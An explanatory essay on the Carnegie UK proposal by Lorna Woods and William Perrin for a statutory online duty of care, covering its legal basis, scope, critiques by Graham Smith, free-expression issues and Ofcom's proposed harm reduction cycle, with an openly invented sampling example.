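# The Carnegie UK proposal for a statutory duty of care online (2018–2019)

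## Who made the proposal and what problem it addressed

The Carnegie UK proposal called for a British statutory duty of care, under which an Act of Parliament would require social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent specified kinds of foreseeable harm to people. A company that had taken enough care would not have broken the law, even if harm still happened. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, developed the proposal between early 2018 and April 2019 with the support of Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation. In *Tracking the work of Professor Lorna Woods OBE and colleagues*, the University of Essex, Woods's employer, credits the work with bringing about the Online Safety Act 2023.

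### The authors and what prompted them

Woods is Professor of Internet Law at Essex and began her career as a solicitor specialising in telecoms, media and technology. Perrin had worked on technology policy since the 1990s, and in government he also dealt with the regulation of gas and electricity, gambling and alcohol licensing. In *Online harm reduction*, Woods and Perrin (2019) describe him as a driving force behind the creation of Ofcom, the UK's independent communications regulator. His role in creating Ofcom is relevant to their later recommendation that it be the regulator under their proposal.

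The Scottish-American philanthropist Andrew Carnegie founded the Carnegie UK Trust (now Carnegie UK) in 1913 to improve the wellbeing of people in the UK and Ireland. Woods and Perrin approached the trust in January 2018 and offered to work unpaid. It eventually bought out some of Woods's time from her university, and by April 2019 Perrin was a trustee.

Woods and Perrin had already worked together on the subject in 2016, when they supported a private member's bill (one that an MP brings forward without the government) by Anna Turley, the Labour MP for Redcar. They did so because of the effect of online abuse on women in public life. They date the bill to late 2016, but Parallel Parliament's *Online Abuse Debate* (2016) shows that Turley had introduced it by 7 July, when she mentioned it in a Commons debate. Its long title, in UK Parliament's *Malicious Communications (Social Media) Bill*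 (2017), covers offences, penalties and sentences for threats on social media. The bill would also have put social media firms on a register under Ofcom and made them filter out threatening content unless an adult user opted out, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook and Twitter Face £2m Fines for Abuse Failings* (2017). Fines could have reached £2m or five per cent of global income, whichever was greater. The bill never became law. The 2018 proposal again included a role for Ofcom and fines based on turnover, but not the compulsory filter.

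In December 2017, six months after the general election, the Committee on Standards in Public Life (2017), which advises the prime minister, published a review of intimidation. It found that a significant proportion of candidates had experienced harassment, abuse and intimidation, and it named the widespread use of social media as the most significant factor. The committee's *Action is needed to stop intimidation in public life* (2017) said that the effect, and probably the intention, was to pressure people into withdrawing from debate or stepping down. The committee had heard from candidates, MPs, parties, the police and social media companies. Their testimony is good evidence that the abuse was real and serious, but weaker evidence of how much social media added to it.

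The Conservative manifesto of May 2017 had promised a code of practice for social media. That October, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published its Internet Safety Strategy Green Paper, a consultation document that set out harms but no definite policy options. Woods and Perrin wanted to supply those options. In *A proposal for harm reduction in social media*, Woods (2018) conceded that some of the stories might be anecdotal and that research was at an early stage, but she thought that, taken together, they suggested market forces and self-regulation were falling short.

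### The documents, 2018–2019

Perrin and Woods first set out the plan in seven posts on Carnegie's website in 2018:

- 27 February, *Can Society Rein in Social Media?*: announces the project, with a duty of care as its likely core.
- 22 March, *Harm Reduction In Social Media – A Proposal*: outlines the duty, and a routine in which companies measure harm, act, and measure again.
- 4 May, *Harm reduction in social media – what can we learn from other models of regulation?*: compares existing regulatory regimes.
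- 8 May, *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care*: explains the legal idea to non-specialists and lists the main harms.
- 8 May, *Which social media services should be regulated for harm reduction?*: proposes a test for which services to cover, at that stage only those with more than about a million users.
- 10 May, *How would a social media harm regulator work?*: describes the regulator's routine and its penalties.
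- 10 May, *Who should regulate to reduce harm in social media services?*: recommends Ofcom and a short bill.

Woods gave oral evidence on 24 April to the House of Lords Communications Committee, which was holding an inquiry into internet regulation. Woods and Perrin (2018) followed up on 11 May with a summary and a full first draft of the scheme.

On 28 January 2019 Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019) published a revised proposal, *Internet Harm Reduction*. Maeve Walsh, a Carnegie associate, had joined the work the previous autumn. After a year of meetings with companies, charities and regulators, they dropped the size threshold and extended the proposal to messaging services that allow large or public groups. The April 2019 report, *Online harm reduction*, consolidated the proposal in one document shortly before the government published its White Paper on online harms. By then the Commons Science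 and Technology Committee, the Lords Communications Committee, the children's charity NSPCC and the Labour Party had all endorsed a duty of care.

### The economic argument

In their opening post, Perrin and Woods suggested that so much reported harm had produced so few detailed plans for regulation because of who was complaining. Earlier digital disruption had hurt established industries, which could afford to lobby until governments passed rules, whereas social media harmed scattered individuals and charities with little money or access to power. Traditional media companies had arguably lost most commercially, but they had long opposed regulation that might affect freedom of expression, and political parties seemed reluctant to regulate platforms on which they campaigned. This explanation is plausible, though the post is a short sketch and gives no evidence about lobbying.

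A lack of political pressure would matter less if the companies had their own reasons to reduce harm. Woods and Perrin argued that the reasons they had were too weak, and they put this in terms of what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person or firm that causes it. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. What happens on a service depends on decisions by the company: its terms of service, its software, and the resources it puts into maintaining the one and enforcing the other.
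2. Some of those decisions make harm more likely, and the harm is costly to users and to society.
3. The company does not pay that cost, so it has little reason to count it when it designs the service.
4. A legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm makes the company spend its own money on prevention, and the cost returns to the firm whose decisions gave rise to it.

Woods and Perrin first drew on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had argued in 1999 that computer code works as the architecture of the internet, permitting some behaviour and preventing other behaviour as walls and doors do. They added that code also nudges people, and cited Sean Parker, a co-founder of Facebook, who had said that the thinking behind applications like Facebook was about how to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible.

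The last step is the "polluter pays" principle, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set out in 1972. A factory that can empty its waste into a river for free will produce too much waste, and making it pay for the damage gives it a reason to produce less. Perrin and Woods called the existing position an "implicit subsidy" because society paid for the harm, which made the companies' accounts look better than they should have. On this view, the duty makes the market more efficient and is fair to victims.

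Step 3 is the weak point, at least in its absolute form, because companies did bear some of the cost of harm. Mobile Marketing Magazine reported that observers thought Twitter's reputation for abuse had helped to put off Salesforce and Disney when it was looking for a buyer in 2016. The claim therefore has to be that companies bore too little of the cost, which depends on amounts, and Woods and Perrin offered no estimate of the external cost. In *House of Lords Communications Committee Inquiry* (2018), they acknowledged that nobody had yet given them a thorough study of how the market was failing, and said they would like to read one.

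The one set of figures Woods and Perrin cited came from research by Doteveryone, a think tank, which found that 70% of people did not realise that free apps make money from data, and 62% did not realise that social media companies do. They reasoned that a market can hardly work efficiently if customers do not know what they are paying. That may well be right, but ignorance about data is a different problem from uncompensated harm to others, and a duty of care would not obviously fix it.

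The comparison with pollution is also limited because few people would miss pollution, whereas the features that spread abuse also spread ordinary conversation. Much of the value of that conversation never reaches the company as revenue. A company that must pay for the harm speech causes, but earns only part of the value it creates, has some reason to restrict too much of it. Much therefore depends on whether the duty applies to the design of the service or to individual posts, and Woods and Perrin insisted that it should apply to design.

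### From negligence to a statutory duty

The phrase "duty of care" comes from negligence, a part of the law of tort, which deals with civil wrongs for which a victim can sue. It is mostly common law, meaning law that judges have built up case by case, and its leading authority is the 1932 House of Lords decision in *Donoghue v Stevenson*. To win, a claimant has to establish four things:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care to avoid this kind of injury.
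2. The defendant breached the duty by falling below the standard of reasonable care.
3. The breach caused the damage.
4. The damage was not too remote or unforeseeable.

Suppose a platform's software recommends a woman's posts to hundreds of hostile strangers, who send her abuse until she is too anxious to work. If she sued the company for negligence, she could struggle at every stage. She would first have to persuade a court that her relationship with the platform was close enough to create a duty. The courts have also been reluctant to compensate mental injury, such as anxiety, that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Another difficulty is that the strangers wrote the messages. English courts have not ruled out liability for what third parties do (Woods and Perrin cite *Everett v Comojo*, a 2011 Court of Appeal case about a stabbing in a nightclub), but such claims rarely succeed.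 Finally, she would need to prove that the company's failing caused her condition, rather than something else in her life. Even if she won, she would be compensated only after the harm had happened, and negligence law does not aim to set standards for an industry.

Parliament has legislated before where the common law fell short. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 gave visitors to land and buildings a clear right to reasonable care, and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put a general duty on employers. A statute can declare that the duty exists, name the harms it covers, including emotional harm, and provide a way to decide how much care is enough. Woods and Perrin add that in such a general system the question of causation in an individual case "falls away". The regulator assesses whether the company's precautions were adequate and does not have to prove that a particular feature injured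 a particular person.

That last advantage comes more from enforcement by a regulator than from statute itself. In May 2018 Perrin and Woods still wanted people to be able to sue over systemic failings, and a claimant seeking damages would presumably have had to prove causation. They dropped the individual right to sue in their 2019 report. A statute also does not make emotional harm easier to define. It leaves the definition to Parliament and a regulator, who can at least consult widely and revise it later, unlike a judge deciding a single case.

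### Six existing regimes

Woods and Perrin looked to Britain's existing regulation of other activities for the structure of the statute. The post of 4 May 2018 covered five regulatory regimes, and the 2019 report added broadcasting.

Perrin and Woods wanted to copy one part of telecoms regulation, which seems the natural model because phone networks also carry other people's messages. Under the Communications Act 2003, a telecoms provider needs no licence in advance, but it must notify Ofcom and meet conditions that Ofcom sets. Perrin and Woods wanted to keep the condition that requires a proper procedure for complaints against the provider itself. They disliked the fact that Ofcom can ultimately suspend a provider's right to operate, because suspending a social network would silence every innocent user along with the guilty. They also thought that conditions written by the regulator were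 too "top-down" for such a fast-moving sector.

Broadcasters face closer control. They need a licence, must be "fit and proper" to hold one, and must meet content standards. Judging individual items in this way would not scale to social media, but the authors were interested in how the standards are set. Parliament lays down broad principles and Ofcom turns them into a detailed code on what is acceptable, which suggests that an independent regulator can decide difficult questions about content without ministers doing so. The authors also noted that broadcasters must employ enough trained, senior staff to comply, which is a requirement about process rather than the content of programmes.

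The age-verification rules in the Digital Economy Act 2017 required pornography sites to keep under-18s out but let them choose how. The rules were useful as a precedent because they gave the regulator a way to put pressure on companies abroad. It could notify payment firms that a site was breaking the rules, so that the firms could consider withdrawing their services. But the precedent was weak, because the rules were still not fully in force when the Carnegie proposal cited them, and the Act did not require the regulator to be independent.

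The proposal took the idea of safety by design from data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must build privacy and security into its systems, match its precautions to the risk, and be able to show how it complied. It must carry out an impact assessment before high-risk processing, and consult the regulator before going ahead if the assessment shows a high risk. The fines are heavy, but the regulator cannot stop a company from handling data altogether.

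The rules on waste are the most directly relevant to the problem of third parties, because they already held people responsible for failing to guard against what others might do. Under the Environmental Protection Act 1990, anyone who handles waste must take all reasonable steps to prevent its harmful disposal, including by other people, and must check that whoever takes it away is authorised. A householder whose builder dumps rubble in a lay-by can face prosecution. Woods and Perrin took the emphasis on prevention from the Act, but thought its duty too broad to copy because it does not specify to whom the duty is owed.

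Woods and Perrin took health and safety law as their main model. The 1974 Act sets out general duties towards employees and the public and leaves employers to choose their precautions after assessing the risks. The duty extends only to what is "reasonably practicable", so an employer may omit a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, can order improvements, prohibit a dangerous activity without closing the business and, as a last resort, prosecute. The Act appealed to Woods and Perrin because it stated a goal rather than listing machines, and so still worked in workplaces very different from those of 1974.

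In support they cited an independent review by Ragnar Löfstedt, who in 2011 found no case for radical change and overwhelming support among respondents for the "reasonably practicable" test. The review is decent evidence that organisations can operate under a general duty. It is weaker evidence that the duty would work on a social network, where the company controls the software but, unlike an employer, cannot give orders to its users.

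## The duty: whom it binds, whom it protects and from what

### A public place rather than a publisher

Arguments about regulating social media usually began with whether a company such as Facebook was a publisher, which chooses what to print and answers for all of it, or a platform, which only stores or carries other people's material. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive, which then applied in the UK, a company hosting other people's material was liable for illegal content only if it knew about the content and failed to remove it quickly. Woods and Perrin thought neither "publisher" nor "platform" fitted companies that do not write the posts but decide which ones people see. They also thought the question unproductive, because it led to disputes about removing the companies' immunity and to rules about content that nobody could apply to so many posts.

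The Carnegie UK proposal compared social media to a place that a company owns and the public uses, such as an office, a bar or a theme park. British law already requires the owners of such places to take reasonable care of the people in them. The comparison also allowed standards to vary between services. A general service open to children should tolerate very little harmful behaviour, as a family theme park does, whereas a site for football fans might allow aggressive but lawful talk.

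The comparison with a building relies on Lessig's view of code as architecture, one constraint on behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. Woods and Perrin claimed that a company chooses the conditions in which people behave well or badly, not that software determines what people do.

They therefore proposed systemic regulation, which oversees a service's design, rules and resources rather than individual posts. In the earlier example, a platform recommends a woman's posts to hundreds of hostile strangers. A systemic regulator would ask whether the company had considered that its recommendations might have this effect, whether she could easily block the strangers, and whether anyone dealt with her complaints, instead of asking which of the strangers' messages broke a rule.

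In a December 2019 paper for Carnegie UK Trust, Woods divided communication on a platform into four stages to show where a company could act: people create content, the service spreads it, other users engage with it, and the company may delete it. Content regulation works mainly at the last stage. Under the duty, a company might act earlier, for example by removing the popularity scores that reward outrageous posts. Deletion would be a last resort, though it would be the right response to some material, such as images of child sexual abuse.

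### The two limbs of the draft duty

The April 2019 report offered a draft of the duty as a starting point. The draft has two parts, which follow sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. All four provisions below apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable".

| | 1974 Act | Draft duty |
|---|---|---|
| People with a direct relationship | Section 2: an employer must ensure the "health, safety and welfare at work" of employees | A company must ensure that users are "free from harm arising from its operation or use" |
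| Other people who may be affected | Section 3: an employer must not expose them "to risks to their health or safety" | A company must ensure that non-users are "not appreciably harmed" by the service's operation or use |

Under the "reasonably practicable" test, a company would have to take a precaution unless the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Foreseeability also matters, and Woods and Perrin cite case law under which an employer is not in breach for failing to guard against an unknown danger.

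Woods and Perrin explained the second limb with the example of someone posting intimate images of a woman on a service she does not use. The 2018 version would not have covered her, because it protected only users. They doubted that the company running the service would owe her a duty of care under the common law either, and they thought the police enforced the criminal law too laxly to deter many offenders. In their January 2019 revision, they accepted that the company might not know about harm to someone it had no relationship with, but pointed out that it might also have given her no way to complain. A complaints form open to everyone is cheap, so the company would almost certainly have to provide one. Paying staff to check every image before it appeared would cost far more, and the company could refuse if that cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

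Non-users get weaker protection than users because the duty covers them only against appreciable harm. The 1974 Act makes a similar distinction, since it protects the health, safety and welfare of employees but only the health and safety of outsiders.

The words "or use" make the duty wider than the argument for it. A company's own decisions help to cause harm from the operation of its service. But harm from use also includes a threat that one person sends to another in a plain message, which could have happened on any service. Woods and Perrin's claim that everything on a service results from corporate decisions is hard to accept in such a case. The threat would still fall within the duty, although the "reasonably practicable" test would limit what the company had to do about it.

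### How the scope changed between 2018 and 2019

In May 2018 Perrin and Woods (2018) proposed four criteria for a qualifying service, one that would fall under the duty. The service had to allow strong two-way or multiway communication, display users' content to the public or a large audience, have more than about a million users in the UK, and not already be subject to detailed regulation, as the press and broadcasters were. The regulator would keep the list of qualifying services, because Perrin and Woods feared for free speech if ministers decided which services were on it.

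Woods and Perrin removed the size threshold in January 2019. The government had announced in May 2018 that it would legislate on the full range of online harms, and people consulted on the proposal asked why it was narrower. Some argued that children could come to terrible harm on a small network. Woods and Perrin added that larger services had suffered from mistakes made while they were growing, and that even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow food hygiene rules.

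Industry representatives warned that regulation might burden small firms and new entrants most, which would help the dominant companies. Woods and Perrin answered that the regulator would expect less of small firms than of large ones, and that a start-up could concentrate on the obvious high risks. This is a reasonable answer about the cost of precautions, but less so about the cost of finding out what the law requires, which even a low-risk firm has to bear. Guidance and shared software, which they also proposed, would reduce that cost. In January they conceded that there was "some justification" for the industry's concern, but the April report omits this concession while repeating the rest of the passage.

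They also changed their minds about messaging. In 2018 they had left out most messaging services as private communication. By 2019 some services allowed very large groups (up to 100,000 people on Telegram, against 256 on WhatsApp), some of which strangers could find and join. The revised proposal treated such groups as neither private nor confidential, and covered any service that allowed large or public groups. One-to-one messages stayed outside the scheme. They did not define "large", and in January they asked whether small groups should be covered too.

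Woods and Perrin could not decide whether the duty should cover search engines, and said they had not had time to consider the matter fully. A company's decisions shape search results just as they shape a social media feed, and YouTube, which the scheme already covered, is also a huge search engine. They also cited research for the news site TechCrunch, in which Microsoft's Bing returned images of child abuse for searches that Google had apparently made safe. But people do not interact much through a search engine, and deciding what the public can find raises questions of impartiality that a duty of care might not be suited to address.

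### The harms

Woods and Perrin wanted Parliament to list the main harms and the regulator to fill in the detail. The list would not be exhaustive, so a company would also have to deal with other harms that it could foresee. The April 2019 report names these:

- **Harmful threats:** threats of violence, sexual threats, harassment and hate crime, which the authors wanted to extend to misogyny.
- **Economic harm:** fraud, scams and abuse of intellectual property.
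- **Harm to national security:** terrorism, violent extremism and state-sponsored cyber warfare.
- **Emotional harm:** serious distress short of a recognised psychiatric illness, for example when many people abuse one person, as well as harm connected with suicide, self-harm or anorexia.
- **Harm to young people:** bullying, grooming, sexual harassment and exposure to disturbing content.
- **Harm to justice and democracy:** intimidation of people in politics beyond robust debate, disinformation, and interference with trials.

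Much of this harm is criminal, but a cruel message or a false claim about a politician may be lawful. Woods and Perrin thought the criminal law was an incomplete list of harms and that a service's design could itself be harmful, for example if it was intentionally addictive. They also wanted companies to act before behaviour became bad enough to be an offence, as they had explained in May 2018.

To justify including emotional harm, Woods and Perrin pointed out that the criminal law had recently begun to recognise it in offences such as stalking and controlling or coercive behaviour. That is a good reason to cover sustained abuse, but a weaker one to cover a single upsetting post. They expected Parliament to find wording that excluded ordinary annoyances, and mentioned one judge's phrase, "grievous non-physical reaction", as a possible model.

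Harm to democracy does not fit the draft duty well. Woods and Perrin borrowed the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between private harms to individuals and public harms to things such as culture and democracy, but both limbs of the duty protect people. A candidate who receives threats has clearly been harmed, but it is much less clear who has been harmed when a false story misleads some voters. The May 2018 list had mentioned only intimidation and the protection of trials under this heading, so the problem grew when Woods and Perrin added disinformation.

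### Graham Smith's objection to the analogy

Graham Smith, an internet lawyer who writes the blog Cyberleagle, examined the comparison with physical places in October 2018. His article, which Inforrm, the blog of the International Forum for Responsible Media, republished, can be set out in steps:

1. Perrin and Woods supported an online duty by comparing social media to places whose occupiers owe their visitors a duty of care.
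2. An occupier's duty concerns physical danger, meaning personal injury and damage to property.
3. It seldom makes the occupier answer for what one visitor does to another.
4. It does not make the occupier answer for what visitors say to each other.
5. Many of the harms on the authors' list consist of users upsetting each other with words.
6. The comparison therefore does not support a duty to prevent those harms.

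Smith tested this on two cases. In *Everett v Comojo*, a nightclub case that Woods and Perrin also cited, a guest stabbed two others. According to the High Court's later account in *Shelbourne v Cancer Research UK*, a waitress had told her manager that she was worried about the attacker but had not told the door supervisors. The Court of Appeal held that the club owed its guests a duty, partly because drinking is known to make some people violent, but had not breached it. How much a club had to do would depend on its history. A club where people had brought in weapons might have to search guests at the door, while one with no history of trouble might only need to train its staff to watch for it.

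The claimant succeeded in the 1991 High Court case *Cunningham v Reading Football Club Ltd*. Visiting fans had broken lumps of concrete off the dilapidated terraces and thrown them, injuring a policeman. Fans had done the same thing at the ground less than four months earlier, and the club had since done nothing to make it harder.

Both cases concern physical injury, as the second step requires. On the third step, they support Woods and Perrin more than Smith acknowledged. Each occupier owed a duty because something about its own business made violence more likely: the club served alcohol, and the missiles came from the football ground itself. Woods and Perrin make a similar argument about a platform whose software sends hostile strangers to someone's page. Smith thought this blamed the company for harm that its users cause. He compared it to treating what passengers say in a railway carriage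 the same way as sparks from the locomotive. The comparison fits a service that only carries messages, but not one that chooses which users to bring into contact.

However, the courts applied a strict test. According to Estates Gazette, a property magazine, the judge in *Cunningham* followed a 1987 House of Lords decision under which the third party's act had to be "highly likely". The proposed duty would require only that harm be reasonably foreseeable. Estates Gazette saw *Everett* as a sign that judges were becoming more willing to hold landowners responsible for what others do on their property, but the decision did not go nearly as far as the proposal.

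The fourth step still holds, since neither case concerned speech. Smith accepted that words can be actions, as in grooming or harassment. For other speech, he argued, a wound is an objective fact, but the effect of words depends on how a person understands and reacts to them, and a platform would have to predict that effect on people it does not know. He cited *Rhodes v OPO*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a man to publish a graphic memoir of his childhood abuse despite a claim that reading it would harm his son.

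Woods and Perrin answer, though their report's main text does not mention Smith, that Parliament creates statutory duties precisely where the common law is inadequate. That shows an online duty need not stop where an occupier's duty stops. But Smith had anticipated this reply and objected that it assumes what Woods and Perrin need to show, which is that the law ought to cover these other harms. He also noted that the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 had simplified the rules about who counted as a visitor without adding new kinds of harm. If the online duty goes further because online harms are different, the case for it has to rest on those harms and on what companies can do about them, not on the comparison with a theme park.

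Part of Smith's criticism applies only to the 2018 version. The 2019 report gives individuals no right to sue, so no court would have to decide whether a company should have predicted how one person would react to one message. The report also models its wording on the 1974 Act, whose duty to employees extends to their welfare. Smith had already argued against this comparison, on the ground that employers have a closer relationship with their staff than occupiers have with visitors. Woods and Perrin thought the comparison sound because users, like employees, have a contract with the company. Smith's objection to including harm caused by speech still applies, and is stronger in one respect, because the revised duty also protects people who have never used the service.

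### Vague harms and the rule of law

In March 2019 Smith raised a separate objection in *A Ten Point Rule of Law Test for a Social Media Duty of Care*. Smith argued that a vague law prevents people from knowing the legal consequences of an action before they take it, and leaves police officers, judges and juries to make policy case by case. Under a duty of care, Smith wrote, users must be able to tell with reasonable certainty which of their posts a company may have to act against.

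His ten questions ask whether a proposal is clear about:

- which companies owe the duty, and to whom
- which effects count as harm, and what speech or conduct causes them
- how much risk is enough, and what sort of person the law imagines reading the post
- whether the harm must be connected to a particular feature of the platform
- when the company must act, and what it must do
- how its action affects other users, and whether damage to lawful speech can cancel the duty

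The April 2019 report does fairly well on the first of these, apart from search engines and the size of groups. It says much less about the rest. It leaves Parliament and the regulator to define emotional harm, and the words "or use" mean that harm need not be connected to any feature. The draft duty also does not mention damage to lawful speech. Smith called harm to society or culture "hopelessly vague", and the report's account of harm to democracy does little to answer that criticism.

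Woods and Perrin replied that competent regulators had had little difficulty working out what harm meant. They quoted the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Grender, who asked why Parliament had understood the word in 2003 but now found it puzzling. The Communications Act of that year told Ofcom to protect the public from "offensive and harmful material" on television and radio. Woods and Perrin thought this was a harder task than defining harm alone. They also cited a new EU directive that used similarly broad terms for video-sharing services.

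Smith had already rejected the idea that a regulator could solve the problem. He argued that a regulator can turn a vague principle into rules but still has the kind of discretion that the rule of law is supposed to restrict. This seems too strong as a general claim, because a published code can be much clearer than the statute behind it, and broadcasters have worked under one for years. But broadcasters are professionals who apply the code to their own programmes. A social media company would apply it to posts by members of the public, who may never have read it. The broadcasting precedent therefore shows that Ofcom can write a workable code, but not that ordinary users could predict how it would affect them.

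### Free expression and neutrality about content

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects speech, including speech that offends or shocks. A state may restrict it only if the restriction is prescribed by law, pursues a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and is necessary in a democratic society, which largely means proportionate. Woods and Perrin argued that the duty could meet these conditions. The Convention also protects private life, which includes a person's psychological integrity, and neither right automatically outweighs the other. In *K.U. v Finland*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the state had to protect a child after someone placed a sexual advertisement in his name on a dating site.

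That case shows that a state may sometimes have to act against harmful speech online. But the court was dealing with a grave threat to a child and asked for effective criminal law, so its ruling does not establish that a general duty covering lawful speech is proportionate. Woods and Perrin also concentrated on the second and third tests. Smith's objection about vagueness concerns the first, because a rule that people cannot understand in advance is hard to describe as prescribed by law.

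They defended the duty as proportionate mainly by arguing that companies could meet it without removing posts, for example through age checks and better reporting tools. In the article that Inforrm republished, Smith had warned that in practice a company told to prevent harm might suppress legitimate speech, and that this would be a new externality created by the duty. A right of appeal would help the person who wrote a deleted post, but not the readers who never saw it. Woods conceded some of this in her paper for Carnegie UK Trust. She wrote that filters which block posts before publication are more severe than later removal, and that concerns about free expression are greatest when companies deal with particular items of content.

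The April report also called the duty "content neutral" because it targeted no particular type of speech. This is hard to reconcile with a list of harms that includes hatred, misogyny and disinformation, which a company can recognise only from what people say. Some of the measures are neutral, such as making every post harder to forward. But a service that recommends fewer videos that make unscientific claims, as Woods noted YouTube had done, is judging their content even though it deletes nothing. The regulator would also judge success by whether the listed harms fell. In December Woods made a narrower claim, that the changes other than removal were unlikely to depend on particular items of content and so might be neutral between points of view. This is more defensible, though still doubtful for disinformation.

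The duty as a whole is therefore not neutral about content, but European human rights law does not require it to be. The "reasonably practicable" test is a greater difficulty because it favours precaution in any close case, whereas Article 10 requires the state to justify each restriction. In a factory, the cost of a guard rail falls mainly on the employer, who has every reason to point it out. But when a company restricts lawful posts, much of the loss falls on the people who wrote them or would have read them. Unless the statute or the regulator's code made the company count that loss as part of the sacrifice, it could comply with the duty by restricting too much.

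## Risk assessment and enforcement by Ofcom

### What a company would have to do

Under Woods and Perrin's proposal, each company would judge which harms it could reasonably foresee on its service and choose its own precautions. Some risks are obvious because the harm has happened before in similar circumstances, but a careful company would also expect some less obvious ones. For example, a video service that lets adults comment on children's videos can foresee grooming because it has happened elsewhere. It might also foresee that a new tool for sending virtual gifts would help an adult win a child's trust, even if nobody had yet misused one. Woods and Perrin did not define the limits of foreseeability, but suggested starting from established practice in health and safety law.

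The April 2019 report proposed that companies internally review new services, new tools and significant revisions before launch, a measure not listed in 2018. A company could then fix a risk in advance or abandon the product. Some companies change their software more than once a day and cannot formally review every change, so much would depend on what counted as "significant", which the report does not define. A small adjustment to a recommendation algorithm may change what millions of users see without their noticing.

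Each company would also publish a statement of the risks it had assessed and show it prominently to all users when the regime began, to new users after that, and again whenever it launched a new service or feature. It would need a process for sorting urgent new problems from minor ones, and it would display a harm rating, agreed with the regulator, on its most prominent screen. The company could generally choose its own precautions, but it would have to submit its approach to child protection, including age verification, for the regulator's approval.

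How much a company had to do would depend on the severity and likelihood of the harm and on the company's size and resources. Large companies would have to deal with a wider range of harms than start-ups. To support this, Woods and Perrin cited the government's 2014 Regulators' Code, under which regulators should take business size into account. They admitted in a footnote to their January 2019 revision that the code did not apply to Ofcom, the regulator they wanted. Small firms would therefore have needed a similar protection in the new statute. Woods and Perrin cited the code again in their April report, without the footnote.

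### The precautionary principle

Opponents of regulation argued that research had shown at most a correlation between social media and harm. Woods and Perrin replied with the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act on good early evidence before the science is settled. They took their version from the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), a British government body that had worked on the problem after the public health controversies of the 1990s. This version applies when there is good reason to believe that harm may occur to health or the environment, and the science is too uncertain to assess the risk with confidence. ILGRA wanted regulators to let a possibly harmful activity continue under supervision rather than ban it.

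In the Carnegie scheme, this principle would guide the regulator in deciding what to put in its code. Companies would face a separate test of what was foreseeable and reasonable. If early studies linked autoplay videos to poor sleep among teenagers, for example, the regulator could list autoplay in its code before anyone had established that it caused the problem. A company would then ask what precaution the risk justified, and might let users switch autoplay off at night rather than remove it.

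The separation is less complete than it looks, because a company could hardly claim it had not foreseen a risk named in the regulator's code. Listing a risk on weak evidence would therefore affect what companies had to do, and their main defence would be that a precaution cost too much for such an uncertain benefit.

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises proposed regulation for the government, issued guidance on such arguments in *Using the precautionary principle* (2020). It warned that someone who read the criteria without the rest of ILGRA's guidance could use them to support any intervention where there was little evidence of a problem. The criteria concern health and the environment, so they fit self-harm and children's sleep reasonably well but do not obviously cover counterfeit goods or political disinformation, which the proposal also listed as harms.

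### The harm reduction cycle

The regulator would supervise companies through a repeating routine, which Woods and Perrin compared to the way one would reduce pollution. It has five steps:

1. The regulator drafts a template for measuring the scope, quantity and impact of harms, and consults the public and the companies on it.
2. Each company adapts the template to its service, takes the measurements and publishes them as a baseline.
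3. The company publishes an action plan. This states what it has already done, what it will do next, when it expects a measurable effect and how far it expects each harm to change.
4. Users, victims and charities comment on the plan, and the regulator says whether it thinks the plan is good enough. The company can reject suggestions, but the regulator takes its responses into account when judging whether it has met the duty.
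5. The company carries out the plan, waits long enough for it to work and measures again.

The second measurement can show that harms have risen, stayed the same or fallen, or that new ones have appeared. If harms have fallen, the company writes a new plan that builds on what worked. If harms have risen or stayed the same, it must act and plan again, and the regulator may conclude that the company is in breach.

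Companies would count what Woods and Perrin called "artefacts" rather than measure the effect on each user. An artefact is a type of content, or a feature such as how an algorithm recommends videos, that is likely to harm a particular audience. The regulator's code would identify most artefacts, and companies would add new ones they could reasonably foresee.

The example below uses invented figures, but the type of service is real. In their May 2018 evidence to the Lords, Woods and Perrin identified Musical.ly, a lip-synching app for teenagers, as apparently high risk because it had few meaningful parental controls. Suppose a similar service takes a first sample. It immediately makes under-16s' accounts private, and over the next three months it stops recommending their videos to adults they do not know. It forecasts that sexual comments from adults will halve. It takes a second sample six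 months after the first.

| Artefact | First sample | Second sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual comments by adults on under-16s' videos | 300 of 10,000 comments (3%) | 120 of 10,000 (1.2%) | Fallen |
| Extreme dieting videos recommended to test accounts | 80 of 2,000 videos (4%) | 82 of 2,000 (4.1%) | Stayed the same |
| Bullying comments | 150 of 10,000 comments (1.5%) | 210 of 10,000 (2.1%) | Risen |
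| Sexual remarks in live-stream chat | Not in the template | 45 of 3,000 remarks (1.5%) | New harm |

The company has beaten its forecast for sexual comments, although some of the same adults may have moved to live streams, which its plan overlooked. It would need a new plan for dieting videos and bullying. The regulator would have to ask whether the company could reasonably have done more, because the rise in bullying alone would not prove a breach.

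### Sampling, encryption and what the counts would show

Woods and Perrin did not want Parliament or the regulator to require constant monitoring of everything people did on a service. Article 15 of the e-Commerce Directive protected privacy and free speech by prohibiting states from imposing a general obligation to monitor. They thought those rights would still matter after Brexit. On a large platform, they argued, statistical sampling would be reliable enough when combined with other evidence, such as the company's complaints log.

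Random sampling works well for measuring common harms. If 3% of all comments are sexual, a random sample of 10,000 will usually give a figure between about 2.7% and 3.3%, so a later fall to 1.2% is very unlikely to be chance. Sampling is much less useful for rare and serious harms. If one sample contained two grooming messages and the next contained one, the difference could easily be chance. Woods and Perrin also suggested tools that give early warning of grooming from patterns of communication, but these work only if they examine a very large number of conversations. They acknowledged that the line between specific and general monitoring was unclear.

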